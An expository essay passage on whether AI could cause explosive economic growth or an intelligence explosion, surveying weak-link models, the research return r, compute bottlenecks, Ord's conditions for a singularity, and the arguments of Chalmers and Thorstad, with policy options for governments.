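When the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, output is the harmonic mean of the quantities of all the tasks, which is one divided by the average of their reciprocals. If every task starts at a quantity of 1, output is also 1. If half of the tasks then become infinitely productive, the reciprocals of their quantities fall to zero and the average falls to 0.5, so output only doubles, to 2.

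The example assumes that the workers in the automated half stay there. If they all move to the other half, they double its quantities, and output rises to 4. The table extends the calculation to an elasticity of 0.2 and to larger shares of tasks. Each entry is the factor by which output grows.

| Tasks made infinitely productive | Elasticity 0.5, workers stay | Elasticity 0.5, workers move | Elasticity 0.2, workers stay | Elasticity 0.2, workers move |
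|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 1.8 | 18 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 3.2 | 316 |

Weak links limit output most when many tasks still need people. The largest gains come late, as the last of these tasks are automated. These gains also depend on whether workers can move to the remaining jobs, and the usual models assume that they can.

Weak links help explain why two centuries of automation have not made growth explode. In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. Growth stays steady, and labour still earns about two-thirds of income even as the share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero. Automated goods become so cheap that people spend a smaller share of their income on them. Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026),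 makes a similar point about computers. A desktop machine now has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, yet the American economy kept growing at about 2 per cent a year.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, try to measure the effect for the United States. They estimate that the productivity of capital at individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of labour. The gains from automation come mainly from replacing slowly improving people with quickly improving machines. This replacement accounts for around half of past growth, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of their talk. The estimates depend on the assumption that firms on average automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first, and Jones and Tonetti warn in the March draft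 that their numbers may change.

Weak-link forecasts vary widely with the speed of automation. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quotes figures from the paper that put output only 4 per cent higher by 2040, with an explosion perhaps detectable some time after 2100. According to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), growth reaches 13 per cent by 2040, several times today's rate, in the fastest scenario, which extends the pace of computer progress to the whole economy.

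### Nordhaus's tests

The Yale economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of an approaching singularity in economic statistics. In his model, growth explodes only if information and computing are good substitutes for other inputs. Signs such as accelerating productivity and a rising share of income going to capital would appear well before the explosion. In a 2015 working paper, Nordhaus found that capital's share had risen but productivity growth had not accelerated, and he concluded that the singularity was not near. He reached the same conclusion in the 2021 journal version.

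These tests can detect a gradual approach but are less useful for detecting a sudden one. In Hanson's model, growth stays at its ordinary rate until machine workers become affordable, so the statistics could look normal shortly before the change. Both versions of Nordhaus's paper also predate AI systems that write software and carry out research tasks. Tests on newer data could produce a different result, although weak links would delay any sign of acceleration in national productivity figures.

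### Replies to the weak-link argument

The blog Bayesian Investor accepts much of Jones's reasoning but predicts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, because it expects automation to arrive earlier than in even the fastest scenario. Coey attributes the disagreement between economists and AI optimists largely to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. Both sides can use the same equation and still disagree about how soon machines will be able to do the last few tasks.

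In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) allows that automating intelligence may have broader effects than electricity or semiconductors did, and considers an economy in which machines can do every human task more cheaply than people. There is no direct historical evidence about such an economy, because people have always had some necessary work that machines could not do.

Physical work is harder to judge. Aghion and colleagues consider a superintelligence that invents better ways to do physical tasks as well as mental ones. Output could then explode. But they also point out that computing speeds have risen about a hundred-billion-fold since the Second World War, while power stations have made modest gains and face limits set by thermodynamics. A superintelligence would have to work within those limits. The weak-link argument is therefore strong against the idea that brilliant software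 alone will soon make the economy explode. It is much weaker against a later explosion in which robots do the physical work, and whether growth then continues depends on energy, materials and other fixed inputs. (Bottlenecks inside AI research raise a separate problem.)

The delay may not apply to the dangers of AI. Jones observes that damage to a single link can be very costly when all the others depend on it, so a system that is superhuman only at programming could still help someone attack the financial system. A government might face serious harm from AI well before it sees the economic growth that would help pay for protection.

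### Saving, ownership and limits on automation

The first variable a government could influence is the saving rate, s. Once machines can do everything, a higher s means faster growth, since the economy turns more of its output into machines. Before that point, saving also affects wages. With Korinek and Suh's parameter values, long-run wages grow fastest, at 18 per cent a year, when machines take over 9 per cent of the remaining tasks annually. If machines take over more than 18 per cent of the remaining tasks annually, automation outpaces the supply of capital and wages stop growing. A government that wanted to protect wages could therefore encourage investment, slow automation, or do both.

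Ownership of capital has no effect on growth in Hanson's model, but it determines who benefits. If people keep a constant share of the capital, average human income could rise rapidly even as wages fall below what a human needs to live on, but those who own no capital would receive only the falling wage. A state could spread ownership through taxes, public funds or grants of shares before wages fell, when citizens would also have more bargaining power. Aghion and colleagues suggest that the same problem could arise between countries if poorer ones lack the credit to buy the most capable machines.

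Rules could also reserve certain tasks for people. In Hanson's example, keeping human labour's weight at 0.05 instead of zero lengthens the doubling time of output from 18 to 27 months. Growth would still be about 31 per cent a year, so a modest reserve of human jobs would not prevent an explosion. Korinek and Suh mention priests, judges and lawmakers as jobs that society might choose to reserve for humans. They also simulate a government that restricts automation to raise wages as fast as possible. It has no reason to intervene for the first 14 years of the baseline AGI scenario. After that, its restrictions keep wages growing instead of collapsing. They reduce output only slightly at first, but eventually the economy produces a tiny fraction of what it could have.

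That rising cost would put the rule under growing pressure. Korinek and Suh expect that keeping judges human will become harder if machines are demonstrably fairer. Their simulation also contains only one economy, whereas a real government would have to enforce its limits while rival states automated the same work and grew faster.

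## The feedback loop when AI improves AI

AI research employs a tiny share of the workforce, so automating it would barely change national output at first. It could still change the speed of AI progress, because the product of the research can itself do research. The statistician I. J. Good made this argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), and Sandberg quotes it beside von Neumann's remark as an early statement of the singularity idea. It runs as follows:

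- An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
- Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
- An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
- There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

It follows that such a machine could design better ones, but not that an intelligence explosion would result. Machines could go on designing better successors forever and still improve very little. If the gains were 10 points, then 5, then 2.5 and so on, they would never total more than 20. Or the gains could stay the same size while each took twice as long as the one before. Good's argument also needs the premise that machines get better at research faster than research gets harder. Later models express this premise in numbers, and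 the dispute about an intelligence explosion is largely about whether it is true.

### The first equations

A machine that outperforms any single person may still be less productive than the thousands of people who improve computers. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Ray Solomonoff (1985) therefore distinguished a machine with roughly human ability in a few fields from one with the capacity of the whole computer science community. Copying would lead from the first to the second, because training the first machine is expensive but transferring its memory to the next one is cheap.

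In his model, N is the size of the research community, people and machines together, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both equal 1 at the start. R is yearly spending on AI, measured so that R = 1 would buy machines equal to the entire human community in one year at starting prices. Then

dN/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = aN

Spending adds researchers, and the percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff set a at 0.173, so that a community of constant size would double the computing power per dollar every four years. Combining the equations gives

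dN/dt = a(N² − 1)/2 + R

Once N is large, the squared term dominates and growth is hyperbolic with p = 2, the exponent of von Foerster's population curve. Any positive R leads to a finite-time singularity. For R = 1, 0.1 and 0.01, Solomonoff printed times of 4.62, 11.11 and 21.51 years, which Sandberg repeats, but the equation gives about 4.5, 11.0 and 21.4. With either set of figures, spending a hundredth as much makes the wait less than five times as long. Another tenfold cut would extend the wait only to about 34 years, because human researchers would go on making computers cheaper in the meantime.

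Solomonoff's own scenario used R = 0.1. In it, the community grows tenfold in nearly ten years and reaches a hundred times its original size only six weeks before the infinity. He considered a hundredfold increase likely but did not take the infinity literally. He thought the critical assumption was that the cost of computing would keep falling exponentially, which had so far required radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits.

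Ord credits Solomonoff with a toy version that leaves out the budget and the human researchers. AI does all the work of improving computers, so every doubling of computing speed also doubles the speed of the researchers. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the next half a year, and the series reaches infinity after four years. (This requires each round of improvement to shrink towards no time at all.)

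The roboticist Hans Moravec linked computer speed V to the world's stock of knowledge X by V = e^X. If a fixed number of people add knowledge without help from computers, then dX/dt = 1 and speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing performance. If computers do all the work, then dX/dt = V and so dV/dt = V², which is again hyperbolic growth with p = 2. If people and computers both contribute, then dX/dt = 1 + V, and growth looks like Moore's law for a long time before it turns sharply towards a singularity.

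Moravec came to think that an exponential link between knowledge and speed was far too optimistic, but several weaker links still produced a singularity. Suppose that designing each generation of machines takes the same amount of thinking. If speed rises in proportion to the generation number, so that the tenth generation is ten times as fast as the first, the design times add up to infinity and no singularity occurs. If speed rises with the square of the generation number instead, the design times add up to only 1.64 times the first one. If the first generation takes two years to design, the singularity then comes after about 3.3 years.

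Solomonoff and Moravec assumed that a constant research community would keep computers improving at a constant percentage rate. Ord points out that Moore's law has needed more and more labour because each improvement is harder to find than the last, a difficulty that Good's argument ignored.

### The current model

Recent models include it by starting from an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

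dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

In this application, A is software efficiency, or how much work an AI system does with a given amount of computing power. L is research effort, and δ is the productivity of each researcher.

The exponent λ describes how much adding researchers speeds up progress. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed at λ = 1 but raises it by only 41 per cent at λ = 0.5. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* attributes the shortfall to duplicated work, since two papers describing the same new algorithm are worth no more than one. Solomonoff, however, argued in an afterthought to his essay for what amounts to a λ above 1. He reasoned that the parts of a large machine would communicate so much better than human colleagues do that multiplying its capacity by n would multiply its scientific output by much more than n.

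The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the percentage growth that the same effort produces.

As long as people do the research, better software does not create more researchers. If AI does all of it, research labour equals computing power times efficiency, L = CA, and substituting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

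With computing power C held constant, this is the basic growth equation with p = 1 + λ − β. Growth is hyperbolic when λ exceeds β, which is Good's missing premise. Equivalently, the research return r = λ/β must exceed 1. Doubling efficiency doubles the workforce, which multiplies the speed of research by 2^λ, but the remaining ideas are harder, which divides it by 2^β.

The ratio r determines whether growth explodes, but not how fast. Li and colleagues illustrate their model with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the central estimates in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a policy paper by Chan and others. These values make r about 1.39. If efficiency initially grows at a rate that would double it every 4.5 months, the singularity comes after nearly 17 months. Halving both λ and β would leave r unchanged but double the time to the singularity.

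Ord adds that these equations describe an explosion of efficiency, or of labour, rather than of intelligence. The systems become cheaper to run and so more numerous, but each is no cleverer than before. He treats the result as something like a lower bound, because the systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

### One case below the threshold and one above

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates the threshold with an example. A single AI system writes one research paper a month. The first two papers contain enough new ideas to double efficiency, so the same hardware can run two systems. Further doublings allow it to run four, then eight. In one case, each doubling requires three times as many papers as the last, and in the other it requires 1.5 times as many.

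| Doubling | Papers needed (tripling) | Months taken | Papers needed (rising by half) | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3rd | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 4th | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |
| All later ones | | Each takes longer | | Infinity after 8 months in total |

With λ = 1, β is about 1.58 and r is 0.63 in the tripling case. Progress slows even though the workforce doubles every time. When the requirement rises by half, β is about 0.58 and r is 1.71. The software then improves a thousandfold about two weeks before the eight months are up.

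Growth below the threshold can still be fast. The computing power used to train a leading model can probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of it afterwards, and Eth and Davidson expect this number to rise into the millions. They guess that full automation might shorten the doubling time of software efficiency from about six months to one or two, though the first such systems might need a great deal of computing for each task, which would delay the jump. If the first doubling takes one month and r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, yet the software improves about 30-fold in just under a year. Eth and Davidson compare this very roughly with today's yearly progress from better software, better hardware and higher spending together. If r is 3 and the first doubling again takes one month, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

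### Estimates of the research return

Researchers can estimate r before AI automates anything. If research effort grows at a steady rate, software efficiency eventually grows r times as fast, so r is roughly the growth rate of software efficiency divided by that of research effort. Eth and Davidson collected estimates for several fields. All except the last come from the research group Epoch AI, which measured effort in image recognition by the number of researchers and analyzed the other fields in a similar way.

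| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Learning efficiency in reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

The last figure is a median efficiency gain of 28 per cent a year divided by growth of about 7 per cent a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. Eth and Davidson warn that it is very rough. They give more weight to image recognition than to the other fields because it is closer to modern AI, and they mention preliminary work by Epoch that found r to be at least as high for language models.

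They then adjust the estimates twice. They first raise them because efficiency data leave out entirely new abilities and some improvements made after training. Each omission might justify raising r by up to a factor of two, which gives a range of about 1 to 4. But all the data come from years when computing power was also growing quickly, so some of the apparent return to research may have come from more powerful hardware. For a world with fixed hardware, they lower the range to about 0.5 to 2, so both outcomes remain possible. The adjustments rest largely on judgement, and either one is large enough to move r across the threshold.

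Davidson and Thomas Houlden (2025) put r at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They also asked how much progress would occur before the software approached its limits. They estimated about a 60 per cent chance that automated research would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten years of progress into the same period.

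The central estimates of r are mostly above 1, but r might change in an explosion, when growth would leave its steady path and research effort could grow a thousandfold in a few months. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists measuring the return to research off that path as an open problem. Company figures on how much work AI agents do cannot settle the matter either because, as Li and colleagues note, they measure activity, not r.

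### Software, chip design and chip production

Fixed hardware is an artificial assumption, because AI could also improve the chips it runs on. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms, training data and ways of using a finished model. In the chip design loop, AI does the research of companies such as NVIDIA and TSMC, which leads to faster chips. In the chip production loop, robots mine the materials and build and run the factories to make more chips.

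They expect automation to reach the software loop first, because software research is entirely digital and AI companies already hold the data on how their own staff work. Chip design would come next, because designers rely on specialised knowledge that passes from master to apprentice and have to test their ideas in the physical world. Chip production would come last, because it requires advanced robots. Earlier loops would probably keep running when later ones started, so there are three likely types of intelligence explosion: one driven by software alone, one by software and chip design, and one by all three loops.

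| Type | Loops involved | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Where it would probably happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Software only | About 3 months to train a leading model | About 50% | The United States |
| AI-technology | Software and chip design | Many months to put new designs into factories and replace the stock of chips | About 75% | The United States and chip-making countries such as Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands |
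| Full-stack | All three | Years to build new factories | About 90% | Also countries with a strong industrial base, such as China and the Gulf states |

These odds assume that neither regulation nor conflict interferes. They are higher in the lower rows of the table because hardware research has produced larger gains than software research. Historically, each doubling of hardware research produced roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar, although the figure would be lower for intellectual work alone. Chip production depends even less on research gains. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, as in the economy where output is AK, and any improvement in the robots raises the return above 1 unless raw materials run short.

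An explosion driven by software alone would thus be both the least certain kind and the most sudden. If the software loop is too weak to accelerate on its own, an explosion could still happen later, but a government would probably have more time to see it coming because new factories take years to build.

Weak loops can also strengthen one another. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin et al., 2026) models an economy with several linked research sectors, in which progress in one makes research in others more productive. Alongside this technological loop is an economic one, in which higher output funds more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the drag from ideas getting harder to find.

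A simplified case with two sectors shows why the links matter. Suppose that AI does all the research on software and chips, and that research labour in both sectors depends on software efficiency multiplied by chip performance. An explosion then occurs if the two values of r add up to more than 1. Two sectors with an r of 0.7 each would explode together, although neither would alone. If AI does only a fraction of the research on chips, that sector's r counts in proportion. With an r of 0.8 for fully automated software research and 5 for chips, automating 5 per cent of chip research adds 0.25, which brings the total to 1.05, just above the threshold.

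In a simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues found that full automation of software research, with 5 per cent automation in other sectors, leads to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks do not change this result if tasks are automated fast enough. Much depends on that condition, as it did in the dispute over weak links, and the six-year figure comes from what the paper calls a simple simulation. The more robust finding is that an estimate of r for software alone can understate the chance of an explosion.

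### Compute, research effort and the share automated

Governments can act on three variables in the model. Computing power, C, is part of the constant k in the basic growth equation, so cutting it delays a singularity without changing the exponent. The delay is smaller when λ is below 1. At λ = 0.5, halving the compute available for AI research lengthens the wait by only 41 per cent. Freezing compute at its current level would not stop the software loop, because the equation already holds C constant. Eth and Davidson also warn that rules based on hardware would soon be outdated. If efficiency doubles every six months, then after a year a developer needs only a quarter as much computation to train an equally capable system, which could then fall below a fixed legal threshold.

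Research effort, L, at first consists mainly of people, whose number depends on funding, visas and universities. After full automation, it consists of the compute that companies use for research instead of for serving customers. A government could limit the share of compute used for research, which would have the same effect on growth as an equal cut in research compute.

Of the three, only the share of research that AI performs changes the exponent. If AI does a fraction f of the research and people do the rest, p becomes 1 + fλ − β, and growth is hyperbolic only when f is greater than 1/r. To prevent a singularity, people would have to keep at least 29 per cent of the work at r = 1.4 and half at r = 2. The formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between the tasks. If the tasks left to people are harder to replace, a smaller human share would be enough, but a larger one would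 be needed if chip research were automated.

Such a rule would be hard to enforce. Inspectors would need access to the laboratories and would have to distinguish real human research from AI work that a human had routinely signed off on. They would also need a good estimate of r, which nobody has.

Eth and Davidson suggest that governments might keep growth close to exponential without knowing r, by tightening restrictions when progress seemed too fast and relaxing them when it seemed too slow, much as they did with COVID lockdowns. Governments would have to react quickly, because if the first doubling takes a month and r is 3, software becomes 16 times as efficient in about ten weeks.

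## What could slow or stop the loop

In practice, AI improves AI in rounds, although the equations for this process treat progress as continuous. An AI system has to help design, train and test its successor before the successor can start work. The time each round takes is called the generation time. Ord found that whether growth reaches a finite-time singularity depends much more on the generation time than on the size of each improvement.

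### Rounds that take time

If rounds of improvement cannot become shorter than some fixed minimum, A stays finite at all times, however steep the rule for improvement. Only a finite number of rounds fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount. Suppose that A starts at 1 and each round adds A² to it. In continuous time, this rule is hyperbolic growth with p = 2, and A becomes infinite after one unit of time. If each round takes one unit of time instead, A grows faster than any exponential but remains finite, going from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million.

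For a singularity, an endless series of rounds must fit into a finite time, which Ord calls the Zeno condition. This requires the rounds to shrink fast enough. They do when each takes half as long as the one before, as in Solomonoff's toy model. But if the nth round takes 12/n months (12, 6, 4, 3 and so on), ten rounds take 35 months, a hundred take 62 and a thousand take 90. The total grows without limit, so this series does not meet the condition.

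Ord's other condition is boundlessness, which means that the gains from all the rounds must add up to more than any finite amount. A gain of one point per round meets this condition, but gains that halve each round do not.

The proof is by cases. If the Zeno condition fails, only finitely many rounds fit in before any given date, and their gains add up to a finite total. If boundlessness fails, the gains stay below a ceiling however many rounds there are. If both conditions hold, infinitely many rounds finish by a fixed date, and A passes every finite level before that date.

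A system that easily meets one condition still cannot reach a singularity if it fails the other. Ord compares a system that multiplies A by 2^A in every round with one that adds only 1/n to A in the nth round. The faster-growing system never reaches a singularity if its rounds shrink as 1/n. The slower one does reach a singularity if its rounds shrink as 1/n^1.01, though this takes about a hundred times the length of its first round. The faster-growing system would be far more dangerous long before then.

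Both of Ord's conditions concern the whole future of the process, so no finite run of measurements can confirm or rule out a singularity without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve. Suppose that some measure of AI, A, grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. This growth is super-exponential, and in the basic growth equation it would have to be hyperbolic. But if the growth rate kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, A would grow as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. It would increase about 1,300-fold in the first year and remain finite on every later date. Falling doubling times don't prove a singularity either, since they can shrink towards zero while every round still takes three months.

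Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. An AI system can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but developing a better way to pretrain a model takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades. The fast loops improve only a small part of the whole, so their gains would probably soon run out without progress in the slow ones.

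If generation time has a floor, and each round still improves A by a constant percentage, Ord expects several phases. At first people do the research, and A grows exponentially. As AI takes over, the rounds get shorter and growth becomes super-exponential. When the rounds cannot get any shorter, growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally A nears a ceiling and flattens out. For example, if each round added 20 per cent and took 10 per cent less time than the one before, starting at a year and with a minimum of a month, A would grow by 20 per cent in the first year. After about nine years it would be growing ninefold a year, and its growth rate would stop rising.

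The ceiling might be well below the greatest intelligence possible. Silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data may each have limits, and the first self-improving system might get stuck before it reached any of them. But even without a singularity, automation that made research ten times as fast, while leaving the shape of the growth curve unchanged, would bring a decade of progress every year.

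### Experiments need chips

Researchers have to test many of their ideas by training models, and a fixed stock of chips can run only so many tests. The weak-link argument therefore applies inside the laboratory too. If AI labour multiplies but the number of chips does not, ideas may wait longer to be tested.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) puts the argument into the λ and β model by making research effort a combination of labour and research compute. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two. If it is above 1, labour can replace compute well enough that an explosion needs only λ greater than β, as before. If it is below 1, compute limits research effort however much labour is added, and growth explodes only if ideas get easier to find as the field advances. But if ideas did get easier to find, human researchers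 alone would be enough to cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

One estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is based on the choices of four AI companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. If a company can easily replace one with the other, it should buy much more compute per employee when wages rise relative to the price of compute. On this basis the elasticity is 2.58, so labour and compute are good substitutes.

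Whitfill and Wu's alternative model counts experiments instead of raw compute. Leading models have grown enormously, so a test at close to full scale now takes far more compute. They therefore divide research compute by training compute to get the number of such tests a company can run. With this measure, they estimate the elasticity of substitution between researchers and experiments at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

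The two estimates conflict because calculations became much cheaper while the price of large experiments rose faster than wages. Over the same period, staff accounted for a shrinking share of research spending. Companies must therefore have bought far more calculations, as one would expect if compute can replace people. They also kept paying for large experiments despite the rising price, which is consistent with people being unable to replace experiments.

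The data cannot show which model is right. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year, and the headcounts include staff who do no research. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. In the experiments model, this implies that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that the estimate could therefore be badly wrong.

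The Forethought report by Eth and Davidson offers several ways round the limit. More efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute, so small tests can sometimes replace large ones. Abundant AI labour could also catch bugs before an experiment starts, choose experiments better and stop them as soon as the result is clear.

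These replies are weaker if progress depends on tests at the largest scale. Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms raise the effective size of the leading models as much as that of the experiments, so the number of full-scale tests that can be run stays the same. Extrapolating from models a thousandth of the size allows a thousand times as many tests, but this is a one-time gain. To keep an explosion going, AI systems would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments, and it is unknown whether they could.

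In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that the usual models assume enough mediocre researchers can replace any brilliant one. On that assumption, enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, how much research a unit of compute yields on tasks AI can already do, from capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all.

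If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people hold everything back. If only capability improves, the same compute has to cover more and more tasks. Let efficiency rise as A^η, let the share of tasks that only people can do shrink as A^(−μ), and let σ, which is below 1, be the elasticity of substitution between tasks. An explosion then requires both

λη/β > 1 and λμ/[(1 − σ)β] > 1

With η = 1, the efficiency condition is the familiar r > 1. The capability condition is new and requires only that the human share shrink fast enough, even if AI never does all of the research.

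Tadepalli estimates the capability return at 3.45, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.60 to 8.22, and the efficiency return at 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion occurs in 49 per cent of his simulations. It occurs in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. His model uses compute only to run the AI researchers and treats their experiments and training runs as requiring none. The 49 per cent figure therefore does not account for the limit that Whitfill and Wu tried to measure.

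### Retraining and other delays

Chips limit how many experiments can run at once, and training time limits how soon the next generation of models can start work. The strongest models gain most of their abilities in pretraining, which can occupy large data centres for months. If each model can design only a slightly better successor, and that successor takes months to train, progress stays slow.

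Forethought's report treats training time as a delay more than a barrier. AI systems could make progress through better prompts, better supporting software and shorter rounds of fine-tuning, none of which requires a new model. They could also use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training takes two months and becomes 30 times as efficient, a developer can finish in 20 days and still have a tenfold gain left for a larger model. Developers also choose the length of training runs partly for commercial reasons, and a company whose model would soon be out of date has good reason to finish early.

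Eth and Davidson argue that if each run is somewhat shorter than the last, run times could eventually approach zero. Ord's theorem shows that shrinking run times are not enough for a singularity. If the runs take 12, 6, 4, 3 months and so on (12/n months for the nth run), each is shorter than the last, but the total time is still infinite.

Li and colleagues reached a similar result for delays that never shrink. In their model, research labour depends on how good AI was some months ago, because improvements take time to deploy, while the difficulty of finding new ideas depends on how good AI is now. Any fixed delay, however short, rules out a finite-time singularity, but growth can still be very fast. With a delay of three months and r at about 1.39, the logarithm of A eventually doubles every 6.4 months. A system that had improved a thousandfold would have improved a millionfold about six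 months later, and a trillionfold about six months after that. The proof also fails if another feedback loop has no delay.

### A spread of explosion dates

Even without delays, the equations could not give an exact date, because discoveries arrive at irregular times. Li and colleagues model this by letting improvements arrive at random, more often as A rises, with each one multiplying A by the same factor. An explosion is still certain if r is above 1 and never happens otherwise, but its date becomes a range. The table uses the same values as the smooth model that gave a singularity after nearly 17 months.

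| Each improvement multiplies A by | Average date (months) | Range containing 90% of dates (months) | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 16.7 | 15.5 to 17.9 | Practically none |
| 1.1 | 17.0 | 13.4 to 21.0 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 19.0 | 9.7 to 31.9 | 14% |
| 10 | 25.2 | 6.9 to 57.0 | 20% |

If progress comes from a few breakthroughs rather than many small steps, the date depends largely on the wait for the first one or two, because there are too few waits for the lucky and unlucky ones to cancel out. The uncertainty also never shrinks relative to the time left. If each improvement doubles A, the standard deviation remains 37 per cent of the expected time left, even just before the explosion and even for someone who knows r exactly.

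Nobody knows r, and this uncertainty matters more than luck. Li and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to a published range for r of about 0.73 to 2.09, which gave a 74 per cent chance that r exceeds 1. If it does, the median wait for the explosion in the smooth model is 17 months, but there is a 15 per cent chance that the wait exceeds five years and a 7 per cent chance that it exceeds ten. The average wait is infinite, because when r is barely above 1 the explosion is certain but extremely remote. Li and colleagues offer these numbers as illustrations, not forecasts.

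### Chalmers's argument

The models assume that research ability can go on rising from one generation of AI to the next. The philosopher David Chalmers gave the best-known argument for this in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He writes AI for a machine of at least human intelligence, AI+ for one more intelligent than any human, and AI++ for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises:

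1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++ before too long. The timescales are cautious. "Soon after" means within decades, and "before long" means within centuries. Each premise is also qualified by "absent defeaters", where defeaters include disasters, a lack of interest in building such machines, and deliberate prevention.

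Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that a working emulation would count as AI. He adds that blind evolution produced human intelligence, so deliberate engineering should be able to as well. The argument requires only a machine that behaves intelligently, so doubts about whether it would understand anything or be conscious don't affect the argument.

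The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Human reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but parents cannot adjust it to get children cleverer than any person who has ever lived. Engineers, however, can keep improving a programming or machine learning method that works. Chalmers calls such methods extendible. A perfect copy of one brain would not be extendible in itself, though its owners could run it faster.

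The argument depends most on its third premise. Chalmers supports it with a proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If people can build a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than themselves, that machine can build one at least 10 per cent more intelligent again, and so on up to AI++. He thinks the thesis may even be too modest, since Alan Turing was only slightly more able than an average person, yet he could design a computer while the average person could design nothing of importance. But Turing worked at the start of a field, before anyone had found the easy ideas.

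The thesis also doesn't specify how long the process takes. If each generation takes a year and brings a 10 per cent gain, a thousandfold increase takes 73 years. This is steady exponential growth. The growth rate rises only if the percentage gains increase from one generation to the next or the generations get shorter.

### Thorstad's objections and the missing scale

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the hypothesis needs far more evidence than its defenders have given. It requires growth to keep accelerating until machines are vastly more intelligent than people. He doubts this will happen because ideas get harder to find, a single slow component can hold back the whole process, and chips are approaching physical limits. He also argues that large increases in computing power have often produced only modest gains in performance.

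As evidence that ideas are getting harder to find, he cites a finding by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that keeping Moore's law going takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This is a serious problem for Chalmers's thesis, which makes no allowance for rising difficulty, but much less of one for the λ and β model. An 18-fold increase is just over four doublings of effort, while chip density doubled about twenty times over the same decades. The research return is therefore nearly 5, far above the threshold for an explosion once AI does the research.

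Thorstad's points about slow components and physical limits are stronger. The compute estimates are consistent with a bottleneck in experiments, and everyone in the debate expects a ceiling, though they disagree about how far above human ability it lies. A ceiling only slightly above human ability would prove Thorstad right, but one a thousand times higher would make little practical difference to a government.

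His point about modest gains depends on how the gains are measured. He argues that in chess and several other fields, exponential growth in computing has brought only linear improvement. But Ord notes that the Elo rating, the usual measure of chess strength, is logarithmic. Equal steps in Elo multiply a player's odds of beating a given opponent by equal factors, so the same record shows linear improvement in Elo and exponential improvement in odds. The results of the games don't determine which scale is right.

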